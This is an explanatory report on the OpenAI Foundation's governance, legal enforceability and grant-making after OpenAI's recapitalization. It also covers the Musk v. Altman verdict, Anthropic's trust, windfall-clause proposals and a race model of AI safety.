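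California's memorandum requires a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. Both statements suggest that an existing director would leave the company's board, but OpenAI instead added somebody new. If an existing director had moved and nobody had joined, two of the eight Foundation directors, or 25 percent, would not have been on the company's board. With three new directors, the figure is two of 11, or 18 percent.

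Delaware asked only for two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and OpenAI has them. *OpenAI Report Card*, which criticizes OpenAI throughout, accepts that it met the requirement. Christiano is also well suited to a committee that needs technical knowledge. But the committee's authority covers safety and security, so the appointment does much less for the public's share of the money. On questions such as how quickly to sell shares or spend the proceeds, Christiano has one of 11 votes.

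OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was still due in early September, according to Not For Private Gain, and the company doesn't appear to have published it by early December. By then, a year had passed since the recapitalization, so the report looks late. But the memorandum says only "at least annually", and OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026. It has published a great deal about its principles and safety work in the meantime, but general posts are a poor substitute for a report that must demonstrate progress toward the mission.

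Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for the report, including the meaning of "safety and security", the committee's resources and whether the Foundation will keep its powers after a stock market listing. All eight concern safety or control. Not For Private Gain has followed the agreement more closely than other critics, but it did not ask the company to report who has received its gains. A useful report could include, for example, the number of people with free access in each country and the value of the services supplied to the Foundation.

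### Who can go to court

Suppose OpenAI Group built a model that designed excellent cancer drugs and sold it to only one manufacturer, which priced the drugs at more than most patients could afford. The patients might say that AGI was not benefiting all of humanity, but they could not sue the company's directors for failing to balance the mission against profit, though others would have a better chance of doing so.

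The attorneys general of Delaware and California have the broadest powers. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's supervises charities that hold assets there. Neither has general authority over how a public benefit corporation prices its products, so they would have to act through the Foundation. They could argue that its directors had breached their duty by keeping company directors who were undermining the mission. That argument would be long and uncertain in the drug example, especially if the Foundation's directors had considered the contract and concluded that it would speed up research.

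California can also enforce the memorandum in San Francisco's superior court. This would be easier if OpenAI had broken a specific term, such as the requirement to publish an annual report. The memorandum has no specific term on distributing gains.

Bonta has shown that he is willing to sue. On 16 November 2026, California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack, after an investigation and a subpoena in September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and promised stronger safeguards. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about such incidents, which seems inconsistent with its promise in the memorandum to keep the office informed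 about its operations.

We can learn less about OpenAI's mission from the suit than it may seem. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which the state could also use against a company with no mission. A victory might force OpenAI to test its models more carefully and pay penalties, but it would not establish how the company has to share its profits.

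Public enforcement also depends on politics. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, and about half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general has good reason to hesitate before taking action that could drive such a company away, and the memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California. Bonta sued despite this incentive, but a later attorney general might not.

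Shareholders can sue if a public benefit corporation's directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits this right to shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company. For OpenAI, at a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. If OpenAI lists its stock as planned, a small group of investors who care about the mission could therefore sue.

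They would still face the lenient standard that Delaware law applies to directors' balancing decisions. The Foundation holds far more than 2 percent of the shares, but if it sued, its directors would be acting against a board on which nine of them sit.

Donors ordinarily can't sue a charity for using their money badly and must leave that to the attorney general. Courts make exceptions in limited cases, such as when the donor attached enforceable conditions to the gift. The most prominent attempt to enforce OpenAI's original promises came from a donor who said that such conditions existed.

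### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping with the breach. A charitable trust is an enforceable obligation to use property for a stated charitable purpose. Musk had to show that early communications with Altman and Brockman had created such a trust and that the two men later violated it, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

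Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after starting a competitor. Both sides had some support for their accounts. Brockman had written in a journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman said that Musk had once tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla.

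Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, which would have gone to a charitable trust. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* adds that he wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and reverse the 2025 restructuring. A complete victory could have restored much of what the nonprofit gave up in the recapitalization. It would also have severely disrupted a company worth $852 billion and destabilized the value of the Foundation's own shares.

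The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives cut-off dates of August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second, and November 2021 for a third, presumably the one against Microsoft. Musk could not base a claim on harm he suffered before its cut-off date.

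OpenAI argued that Musk had known enough to sue years earlier, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. His side said that investment had removed the caps on profits, but the caps in fact lasted until October 2025.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims as untimely. Before the trial, she had twice refused to dismiss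 the case on these grounds because the two sides disputed what Musk had learned and when. After hearing the evidence, she said a substantial amount of it supported the jury's finding.

Nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI's founders created a charitable trust, or on whether they breached one by building a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the decision "a substantive one", arguing that Musk had held back the claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. The jury did reject Musk's account of the timing, but it did not find that OpenAI had kept its promises. It also did not find that Altman and Brockman stole a charity, although Musk says there is "no question" that they did.

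Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is not clear whether he has. xAI's separate appeal before that court concerns data-center trade secrets. An appeal in Musk v. Altman would be difficult, as the judge indicated, because appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings, such as when somebody knew enough to sue. Even a successful appeal might only lead to another trial.

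The verdict has little bearing on a challenge to the October 2025 recapitalization. If the same three-year limit applied and ran from the closing, a plaintiff could file a claim for breach of charitable trust as late as October 2028. A donor would still have to prove a right to sue. The attorneys general already have that right, but they agreed not to object to the recapitalization.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

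OpenAI's Foundation has appointed all of OpenAI's directors from the start, while Anthropic set up a trust whose power to elect directors grows over time. When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, it gave the trust a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors, rising to a majority of the board. The trust was to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic.

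Anthropic's trustees have less power in theory than the Foundation but are better separated from the business. They choose directors for Anthropic but do not make up most of its board, so they don't have to switch between two sets of duties the way nine of the Foundation's directors do. They also have no shares that would lose value if Anthropic delayed a product. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, so even a director who cares only about charity has a reason to want the company to grow.

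The Trust is more exposed to shareholders than the Foundation is. Under the 2023 design, a sufficiently large supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, while OpenAI's shareholders can't take away the Foundation's Class N rights unless the Foundation agrees. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 spread its shares among more owners, which may have made such a supermajority harder to assemble, but those owners may care less about the company's purpose than its early backers did.

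The Trust does not distribute Anthropic's gains. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and therefore no dividends to give away, so the public can benefit from the Trust only through the directors it elects. Those directors could favor wider access or larger donations, within the limits of what a public benefit corporation's directors may do, but the Trust does not require either.

The Trust was still part of Anthropic's structure in November 2026, when *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared that structure with those of OpenAI and Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of financial interest. They certainly face the same pressure to raise money. But "any" is too strong if Kolter's testimony is accurate, because OpenAI's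 safety committee has asked the company to wait at least twice. It is hard to judge how well the committee has resisted market pressure without knowing how long those delays lasted or what they cost.

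## What the OpenAI Foundation has given away so far

The OpenAI Foundation can influence who benefits from OpenAI through its control of the company, but it has to make grants to give money away. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, and it ended the year with about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights. The grants equaled about 0.025 percent of that amount. The dollar figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the same totals.

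That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held its shares for only two months when the year ended. It has given much more in 2026, though less than its announcements might suggest.

### Money held, pledged, approved and paid

The Foundation's reported wealth is an estimate of what its shares and warrant are worth. When it pledges money, it announces what it intends to give, often without naming recipients. When it approves a grant, it commits a sum to a particular organization, but it may pay that sum over several years, and the recipient can spend only what has been paid so far.

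The Foundation's largest pledge, made in October 2025, is $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for preparing society for the challenges of more capable AI. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* notes that the pledge has no time frame. In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year, partly as a start on the $25 billion. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网.

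| Year | Wealth held at year-end | Pledged or approved that year | Grants paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | — | — | at most $51 million |
| 2019 | — | — | at most $3.3 million |
| 2020 | — | — | — |
| 2021 | — | — | at most $1.4 million |
| 2022 | — | — | at most $1.3 million |
| 2023 | $22.7 million | — | $2.6 million |
| 2024 | $14.7 million | — | $7.6 million |
| 2025 | $167 billion | $25 billion pledged, plus a $50 million community fund | about $41 million |
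| 2026, to early December | over $180 billion early in the year, without the warrant | at least $1 billion pledged, $1 billion approved | several hundred million dollars |

The "at most" figures are the nonprofit's total spending, which sets an upper limit on its grants. In 2018 the nonprofit still ran OpenAI's laboratory, so most of the $51 million probably paid for research. Its spending fell sharply the next year because the new for-profit business took over that work, so the drop is weak evidence of how generous the nonprofit was.

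The figures for 2021 and 2022 are inferred from the nonprofit's lobbying allowances, which the tax code sets according to total spending. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists these allowances for earlier years. For a charity of this size, the allowance is $175,000 plus 10 percent of any spending above $1 million, so the 2021 allowance of $213,956 corresponds to spending of about $1.39 million.

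The OpenAI Foundation gave away about five times as much money in 2025 as in 2024, but its grants fell from 52 percent of its year-end assets to 0.025 percent. The rate fell mainly because the recapitalization had turned the nonprofit's rights in OpenAI into shares with a price. The $14.7 million in assets recorded at the end of 2024 clearly left out the market value of those rights.

The Foundation has already kept Taylor's promise to invest $1 billion, nearly four months early, if approving grants counts as investing. If only money paid out counts, it has more to pay by late March 2027. The $25 billion pledge is much harder to judge. At $1 billion a year, fulfilling it would take 25 years or longer, because some of the annual spending goes to jobs and community programs that the pledge doesn't cover.

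### Why no minimum payout applies

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity under US law, not a private foundation. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, generally have to spend about 5 percent of their investment assets on charity each year. Public charities, which get a large enough share of their support from the wider public to qualify for that status, have no such minimum.

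To qualify as a public charity, the Foundation has to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. OpenAI reported 86.75 percent for 2020 to 2024, based on $7.7 million in donations and $1.2 million in interest and similar income. The test doesn't count a charity's assets, so a charity with $167 billion can pass it with a few million dollars in gifts. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the UCLA scholar Ellen Aprill, explains how the Foundation continues to qualify after the recapitalization.

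Dividends from OpenAI Group could eventually threaten that status. The test counts dividends, though not gains from selling shares. If OpenAI Group paid the Foundation a dividend of just $100 million and the Foundation's other income stayed at the 2020–2024 level, the public's share of its support would fall to about 7 percent. The Foundation would then have to qualify on some other basis or become a private foundation.

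A 5 percent minimum on $167 billion would be $8.35 billion a year, about 200 times what the Foundation gave in 2025. The $1 billion it has approved in 2026 is about 0.6 percent of the $167 billion. If "several hundred million dollars" means $500 million, the Foundation has paid out about 0.3 percent.

Forcing the OpenAI Foundation to become a private foundation might get more money to the public but weaken its control of the company. A private foundation and its insiders generally can't own more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, and the OpenAI Foundation probably owns slightly more than that. Its exclusive right to appoint the company's directors would also fit awkwardly with a rule meant to stop foundations from running businesses. Congress could instead require a minimum payout from very rich public charities, but for now the Foundation's directors decide how much to give.

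### Turning shares into cash

The Foundation can't spend most of its wealth directly. About 16 percent of the $167 billion is the estimated value of its warrant, which won't pay anything before 2040. The rest is stock in one company, OpenAI, which loses money and is therefore unlikely to pay dividends soon. If OpenAI's share price had halved, the Foundation's year-end shares would have lost about $70 billion in value.

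The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million in cash, which would not have covered even that year's grants, so it must have obtained more. It could have sold shares, borrowed, or received money from the company, but press reports on the filing don't identify the source.

OpenAI is still private, so the Foundation can't sell its shares on a stock exchange. Private companies commonly require shareholders to get consent before selling, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any limits on the Foundation's sales. The Foundation would also need to find buyers. If it had tried to sell $8.35 billion of stock late in 2026, it would have competed for investors' money with OpenAI's own unfinished funding round, and the directors who sit on both boards would have faced an awkward choice.

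Selling shares has a modest effect on the Foundation's control of OpenAI. To raise $8.35 billion at the end-of-2025 price, the Foundation would have had to sell about 6 percent of its shares. Suppose it owns 21.5 percent of OpenAI and sells 6 percent of its remaining shares every year for ten years. Its stake would fall to about 11.6 percent, even if the company issued no new stock. Other shareholders could then remove a director with about 75 percent of their votes, down from 85 percent, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement. If the share price rose by more than about 6.4 percent a year, the Foundation's remaining stake would still grow in value.

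A stock market listing would make selling much easier, but large shareholders typically agree not to sell for around six months afterward. The Foundation would then have to time its sales carefully, because most of its directors know confidential things about the company. It would probably also sell slowly, since selling billions of dollars of stock at once would push down the price of its remaining shares. In May 2026 OpenAI was aiming to list as early as September, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026). The listing is now planned for 2027, so the Foundation may not be able to sell freely on an exchange until late that year or 2028.

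These obstacles explain why the Foundation can't give away $50 billion next year, but they are a poor explanation for giving only $41 million in 2025 or stopping at $1 billion in 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one funding round, so it could surely have found buyers for another billion or two of the Foundation's shares.

### Whether the Foundation is moving too slowly

When the Foundation announced most of its 2025 grants, Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called them OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to date but "a small fraction" of its equity. Not For Private Gain made the same complaint about the $1 billion. Others worry more about who makes the decisions. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that watchdog groups are concerned about the overlap between the two boards, and that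 the Foundation still hadn't found an executive director by June. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that nonprofit advocates fear the country's largest charity could set a precedent for a new kind of corporate philanthropy.

The Foundation answers that it has only just started. Taylor wrote that it "will learn quickly" and promised to invest in solutions that can grow. In 2024 the nonprofit did have only one employee and a total payroll of $14,076. In 2026 it hired a finance chief and program heads, including Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. A charity that tried to spend $8 billion before hiring such people would probably waste a lot of it.

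The OpenAI Foundation's giving doesn't look slow next to the Gates Foundation's spending on AI. The Gates Foundation, whose endowment was $92 billion in June, plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, according to Observer's *Bill Gates Is Spending $1 Billion* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months. But AI is only one part of the Gates Foundation's work, while the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion appears to be nearly all its giving.

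The Foundation may have less trouble finding worthy recipients than finding staff. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied for the first round of the People-First AI Fund, its program for community groups, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The Foundation chose 208 of them and gave an average of about $195,000 each. Grants of that size to every applicant would have cost about $580 million, or 0.35 percent of the Foundation's wealth. Many applicants presumably didn't deserve a grant, but the Foundation could have afforded to accept far more than 7 percent.

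OpenAI also argues that if the Foundation keeps its shares, its giving can grow along with the company. The stake's rise from $130 billion at closing to over $180 billion early in 2026 supports this so far. If the Foundation had sold 5 percent of the stake on the first day, it would have missed a gain of about $2.5 billion within months.

This argument fits badly with OpenAI's reason for the exchange, which was that the nonprofit needed major resources before AGI arrived. If Altman was right to expect an internal AGI by the end of 2026, the Foundation will have paid out well under 1 percent of its wealth by then. Saving most of the money may still be sensible, since scientists could later use better AI to spend it well, but then the nonprofit needed the cash less urgently than OpenAI suggested when the nonprofit gave up its claim on the best outcomes.

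### Who receives the money

In 2024 the nonprofit made 22 grants totaling $7.6 million, all to recipients with US addresses. About $6.3 million went to AI safety research, mostly at universities, and the rest went to causes such as farming, education and economic opportunity. The largest grant was $1 million for an AI safety fund run by the Meridian Institute, though Observer reports that the fund has since disbanded.

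The focus changed in 2025, when the first People-First round accounted for $40.5 million of the roughly $41 million given that year, leaving about $500,000 for everything else. Unless the Foundation paid part of that round later, it must have spent far less on AI safety in 2025 than in 2024, even though it had become thousands of times richer on paper.

The main programs it has announced in 2026 are much broader:

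- $250 million for jobs and the economy.
- More than $225 million for life sciences, including $100 million focused on Alzheimer's disease and more than $125 million for open scientific data.
- More than $130 million for AI resilience, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on children. The Foundation was still finalizing these grants in June.
- $100 million for the Common Health Coalition, a US group that works to get proven treatments to patients.
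- $59.5 million for community groups, health charities and local journalism.
- $50 million for a joint program with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services.

These programs total about $815 million if the OpenAI Foundation pays for all of the cities program. Health and life sciences get the largest share, roughly 40 percent.

The named recipients are still overwhelmingly American, though about 96 percent of people live outside the United States. The latest People-First round went to 163 nonprofits in 35 US states and Washington, D.C., according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The health coalition will begin with hepatitis C in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. This may be starting to change, as the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) has invited cities around the world to apply to the joint program, and in September the OpenAI Foundation announced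 work on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers. OpenAI, the company, has a separate $50 million health project in Africa with the Gates Foundation.

A grant recipient's address doesn't always show who benefits. A 2024 grant gave $100,000 to Digital Green, which has an office in San Francisco but builds an AI assistant that advises small-scale farmers in their own languages. Medical research in North Carolina could also help patients anywhere. Even so, a charity whose mission covers all of humanity will need far more partners outside the United States, where its donors, directors and regulators are based.

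### Whether grants share the gains with humanity

At the Foundation's current scale of giving, it makes more sense to pay for things that many people can use at once than to divide the money among everyone on Earth. Split equally, the 2025 grants would have come to half a cent per person, and the $1 billion approved in 2026 would come to about 12 cents. Even a 5 percent payout would give each person only about a dollar.

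Some of the Foundation's grants pay for scientific data, which any researcher could use without leaving less for others. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. They give the example of OpenADMET, which will produce open data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs. About 90 percent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because researchers predict these processes badly. Another grant will fund a test of whether CTD Commons can obtain and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, so that later teams don't repeat the same mistakes.

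Patients still have to get the resulting drugs. A highly effective cure for hepatitis C has existed for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated, according to Anna Makanju in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*. A coalition in another of the Foundation's programs hopes to double cure rates in its first four states by using AI to find patients who have dropped out of care. If Foundation-funded research leads to an Alzheimer's drug, how widely people benefit will depend on the drug's price and on who can get a diagnosis. The Foundation could help by making affordable access a condition of its grants.

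Safety grants benefit the public differently. If better biosecurity prevents a pandemic, nearly everyone gains, and poor countries may gain most, but nobody becomes richer. Preventing harm fits the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, but it hardly counts as sharing the profits. OpenAI's shareholders also benefit when charity pays to reduce risks that their company helps create. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience program, wrote that "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe", as Inside Philanthropy reports. That is a good reason to fund the work, though arguably the company should pay for more of it out of its own budget.

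Some community grants come closer to giving people money. Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven, has eliminated more than $150 million of debt for over 47,000 patients, or about $3,200 each. It plans to use AI to reach $1 billion in debt eliminated. The Foundation can't take credit for results that predate its grant, but this type of grant could return far more to poor households than it costs. The People-First AI Fund lets recipients choose any AI product or none, which addresses the suspicion that the fund exists to find customers for ChatGPT.

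Most of the benefit may also come from something other than grants. In the Associated Press story carried by WTOP, Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as where the money goes. OpenAI would agree, given how many people use ChatGPT for free. But ordinary companies also make free products that benefit people, and OpenAI promised its nonprofit more than that.

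The $250 million jobs program deals most directly with who gets AI's gains. According to Next Wave Wire, it will track AI's effects on the economy, support workers through near-term disruption and look for ways to spread the benefits more widely. As direct aid, the money would come to only about $1.50 for each American worker. It could be much more useful for testing policies, such as new forms of income support, that governments could then fund on a scale no charity can match.

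## Pledges to give away future profits or personal fortunes

The OpenAI Foundation can give money away because it owns a large part of OpenAI. A developer without such a parent could promise part of its future profits, and its founders could promise part of their own wealth. Researchers have worked out in detail how a company could pledge its profits, but no developer appears to have made such a pledge. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, which were worth well over $100 billion when the company went public in November 2026.

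### How the windfall clause works

A windfall clause is a company's promise to donate a large part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The company makes the promise before it has a serious prospect of earning that much. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues introduced the idea in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues filled in the details in a longer work of the same name (2020). They suggest that profits, measured before income tax, become a windfall at about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

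The donation rate rises in brackets, like an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below only as an illustration. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, roughly today's level, and a company earns 3 percent of that, or $3.6 trillion, in one year.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Donation owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 percent | $120 billion | nothing |
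| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent | $1.08 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent | $2.4 trillion | $480 billion |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent | nothing | nothing |

The company would owe $490.8 billion, or 13.6 percent of its profit. The higher rate applies only to profit above the windfall line, so the company never loses money by earning more. Even a company that earned a tenth of world output would owe only about 18 percent of its profit.

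Payments would start at an annual profit of $120 billion, more than twice OpenAI's revenue. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company that would have owed anything. They tied the thresholds to world output because AI might make the economy much larger, which would make a trillion dollars of profit less remarkable.

The small payments below the windfall line get the company used to paying and give the recipients practice while little is at stake. They would also help show in court that the company meant its promise to be binding.

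### How it differs from a profit cap and a tax

OpenAI's old cap limited what each investor could receive, while a windfall clause takes a share of the whole company's yearly profit. If an investor made a thousand times its money in a company that never earned a windfall, the clause would not apply.

A cap can also leave much more for the public. If OpenAI had earned and paid out $3.6 trillion under the 2023 caps, its nonprofit would have received more than $3.3 trillion, compared with $491 billion under the illustrative clause. Even a 21.5 percent shareholding, about what the Foundation has now, would bring in $774 billion if OpenAI paid out the same profit as dividends. These figures ignore taxes. The clause's one advantage over both is that payment would be due every year, not whenever OpenAI chose to pay out its profits.

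Unlike a windfall clause, a tax doesn't need a company's consent, and elected governments would decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. But a single willing company can sign a clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can go anywhere in the world, whereas a US tax on a US company would mostly benefit Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, but not a poorly designed national one, and they suggest that an independent body could decide whether a tax qualifies.

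They also tell companies that signing could make governments less likely to tax them heavily. This selling point is awkward because the public would lose if a 13.6 percent donation prevented a larger tax.

### Whether directors can sign and courts can enforce it

The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation need a business reason to give its money away. Courts defer heavily to directors and accept reasons as vague as goodwill, but the gift must be reasonable in size. As a guide, Delaware courts look at the federal limit on corporate tax deductions for charity, which is 10 percent of taxable income. A donation of 13.6 percent of profit would exceed that limit.

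O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its likely cost on the day the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that much outright to run a small company would have been absurd, but the options were reasonable because success on that scale was so unlikely.

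*The Windfall Clause* estimates that signing its proposed pledge in 2019 would have cost a company about $649 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The estimate assumes a 1 percent chance that the company would owe $488 billion a year from 2060 onward, and it discounts future payments by 10 percent a year.

That estimate is out of date. If a leading developer signed today and had a 10 percent chance of owing the same sum every year from 2032, the promise would cost about $259 billion by the same method, or 400 times as much. Its directors could hardly defend that as ordinary corporate giving. But OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors can cite the public benefit as well as goodwill. They could also ask shareholders to approve the clause.

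Once a company has signed, its pledge looks fairly enforceable. The company would make its promise to a "distributor", an organization that receives the money and passes it on. If the distributor promised something in return, such as setting up programs and publicizing the company's generosity, the clause would be an ordinary contract. Even without a promise in return, American courts often enforce promises to charities. In a standard legal illustration, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five installments and dies after paying two, and the donor's estate has to pay the rest.

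Shareholders could sue to stop the payments, but they would probably have only three years from the signing, even if the first large payment came decades later. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a Delaware case in which a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986. The court ruled that any wrong happened when the company made the contract, and that later payments were not new wrongs. Such a deadline would help protect the money pledged to the public, although a deadline also defeated Musk's attempt to enforce OpenAI's early promises. Some doubt remains because no court has ruled on a windfall clause.

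### Ways the clause could fail

A company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits elsewhere. The clause could prevent the simplest forms of this by covering the parent company and all its subsidiaries. If the company sold its AI to a business that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit, so its shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller. A company also can't legally pay dividends out of money it owes to someone else.

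A company that spends all its income and never declares a large profit is harder to deal with, because its shareholders could still get rich by selling their shares at a higher price. Anthropic reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it went public, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but it would almost certainly owe nothing under the illustrative brackets. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the donation on the company's market value, which managers can't easily push down without upsetting shareholders. The company might then owe cash it doesn't have, so donating newly created shares may be better.

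Rivals might also refuse to sign, and investors might prefer those rivals because they could keep all their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues again suggest donating shares. The signatory could give the distributor ordinary nonvoting shares and sell new investors preferred shares. That could keep investors interested, but only by putting their claim on the profits ahead of the public's.

It is also unclear why a likely winner would sign. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would improve a company's reputation and make hiring easier long before it had to pay. One study they cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38 percent lower wages than those with a poor one. They admit, though, that a company should become less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall grows. The companies most willing to sign would therefore be those least likely to owe anything.

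Someone then has to choose who receives the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe three options: a panel of experts that funds the most effective projects, a trust that benefits every living person equally, and a fund that applies AI to the United Nations' development goals. If the trust divided $491 billion equally, everyone would get about $60 a year, which would matter a great deal to the world's poorest people but very little to most Americans. Experts could probably do more good with the money, but they would have a weaker claim to represent the people it belongs to. The rules could bar the experts from approving grants that mainly benefit their own countries and give an outside party the right to sue over misuse.

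A company that earns several percent of world output might be powerful enough to defy a court. O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts in stable countries, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. They concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. The clause would also leave the AI under private control.

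### A model of companies that share the prize

A windfall clause might make AI development safer as well as fairer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this with a model of companies racing to build AI that would transform society. Each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a disaster if that company wins. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins.

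In a disaster, every company gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, which the model calls enmity, measures how much a company minds losing. If e is 0.5, losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster. When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses this level of safety:

Safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

"Lead" is the gap in capability between the top two companies. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

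Now suppose the winner must donate a share t of the prize. Let w measure how much companies mind the money going to good causes, on the same scale as e. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the companies behave as if e had fallen to:

e × (1 − t) ÷ (1 − t × w)

If the winner donates half the prize and w is 0.3, e falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.68. The winner's average payoff also rises, from 0.4 to 0.58, because the winner is much more likely to avoid a disaster and receive the rest of the prize.

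In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company puts itself at a disadvantage by signing alone. Companies sign if they expect to do better with everyone signed than with no clause. In the main example, with two companies, both would pledge the entire prize as long as they considered donating it no more than about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Companies become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous, for instance when there are more competitors or their capabilities are closer.

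Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, although the leader might want to negotiate a smaller donation. That seems too optimistic. A company with a big enough lead would choose full safety anyway, so under the clause it would give up part of the prize and get nothing in return. By the model's formulas, this happens about 56 percent of the time in the two-company example. The trailing companies would still want the clause, but the leader would have to pay.

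The results also depend on a large donation. A donation of 13.6 percent, as in the earlier example, would raise safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. The model assumes that every serious competitor signs, that the winner pays, that more safety always means slower development, and that a disaster hurts all the companies equally. It is a good reason to think that sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but weak evidence that real companies would agree to share it.

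### Shares instead of profits

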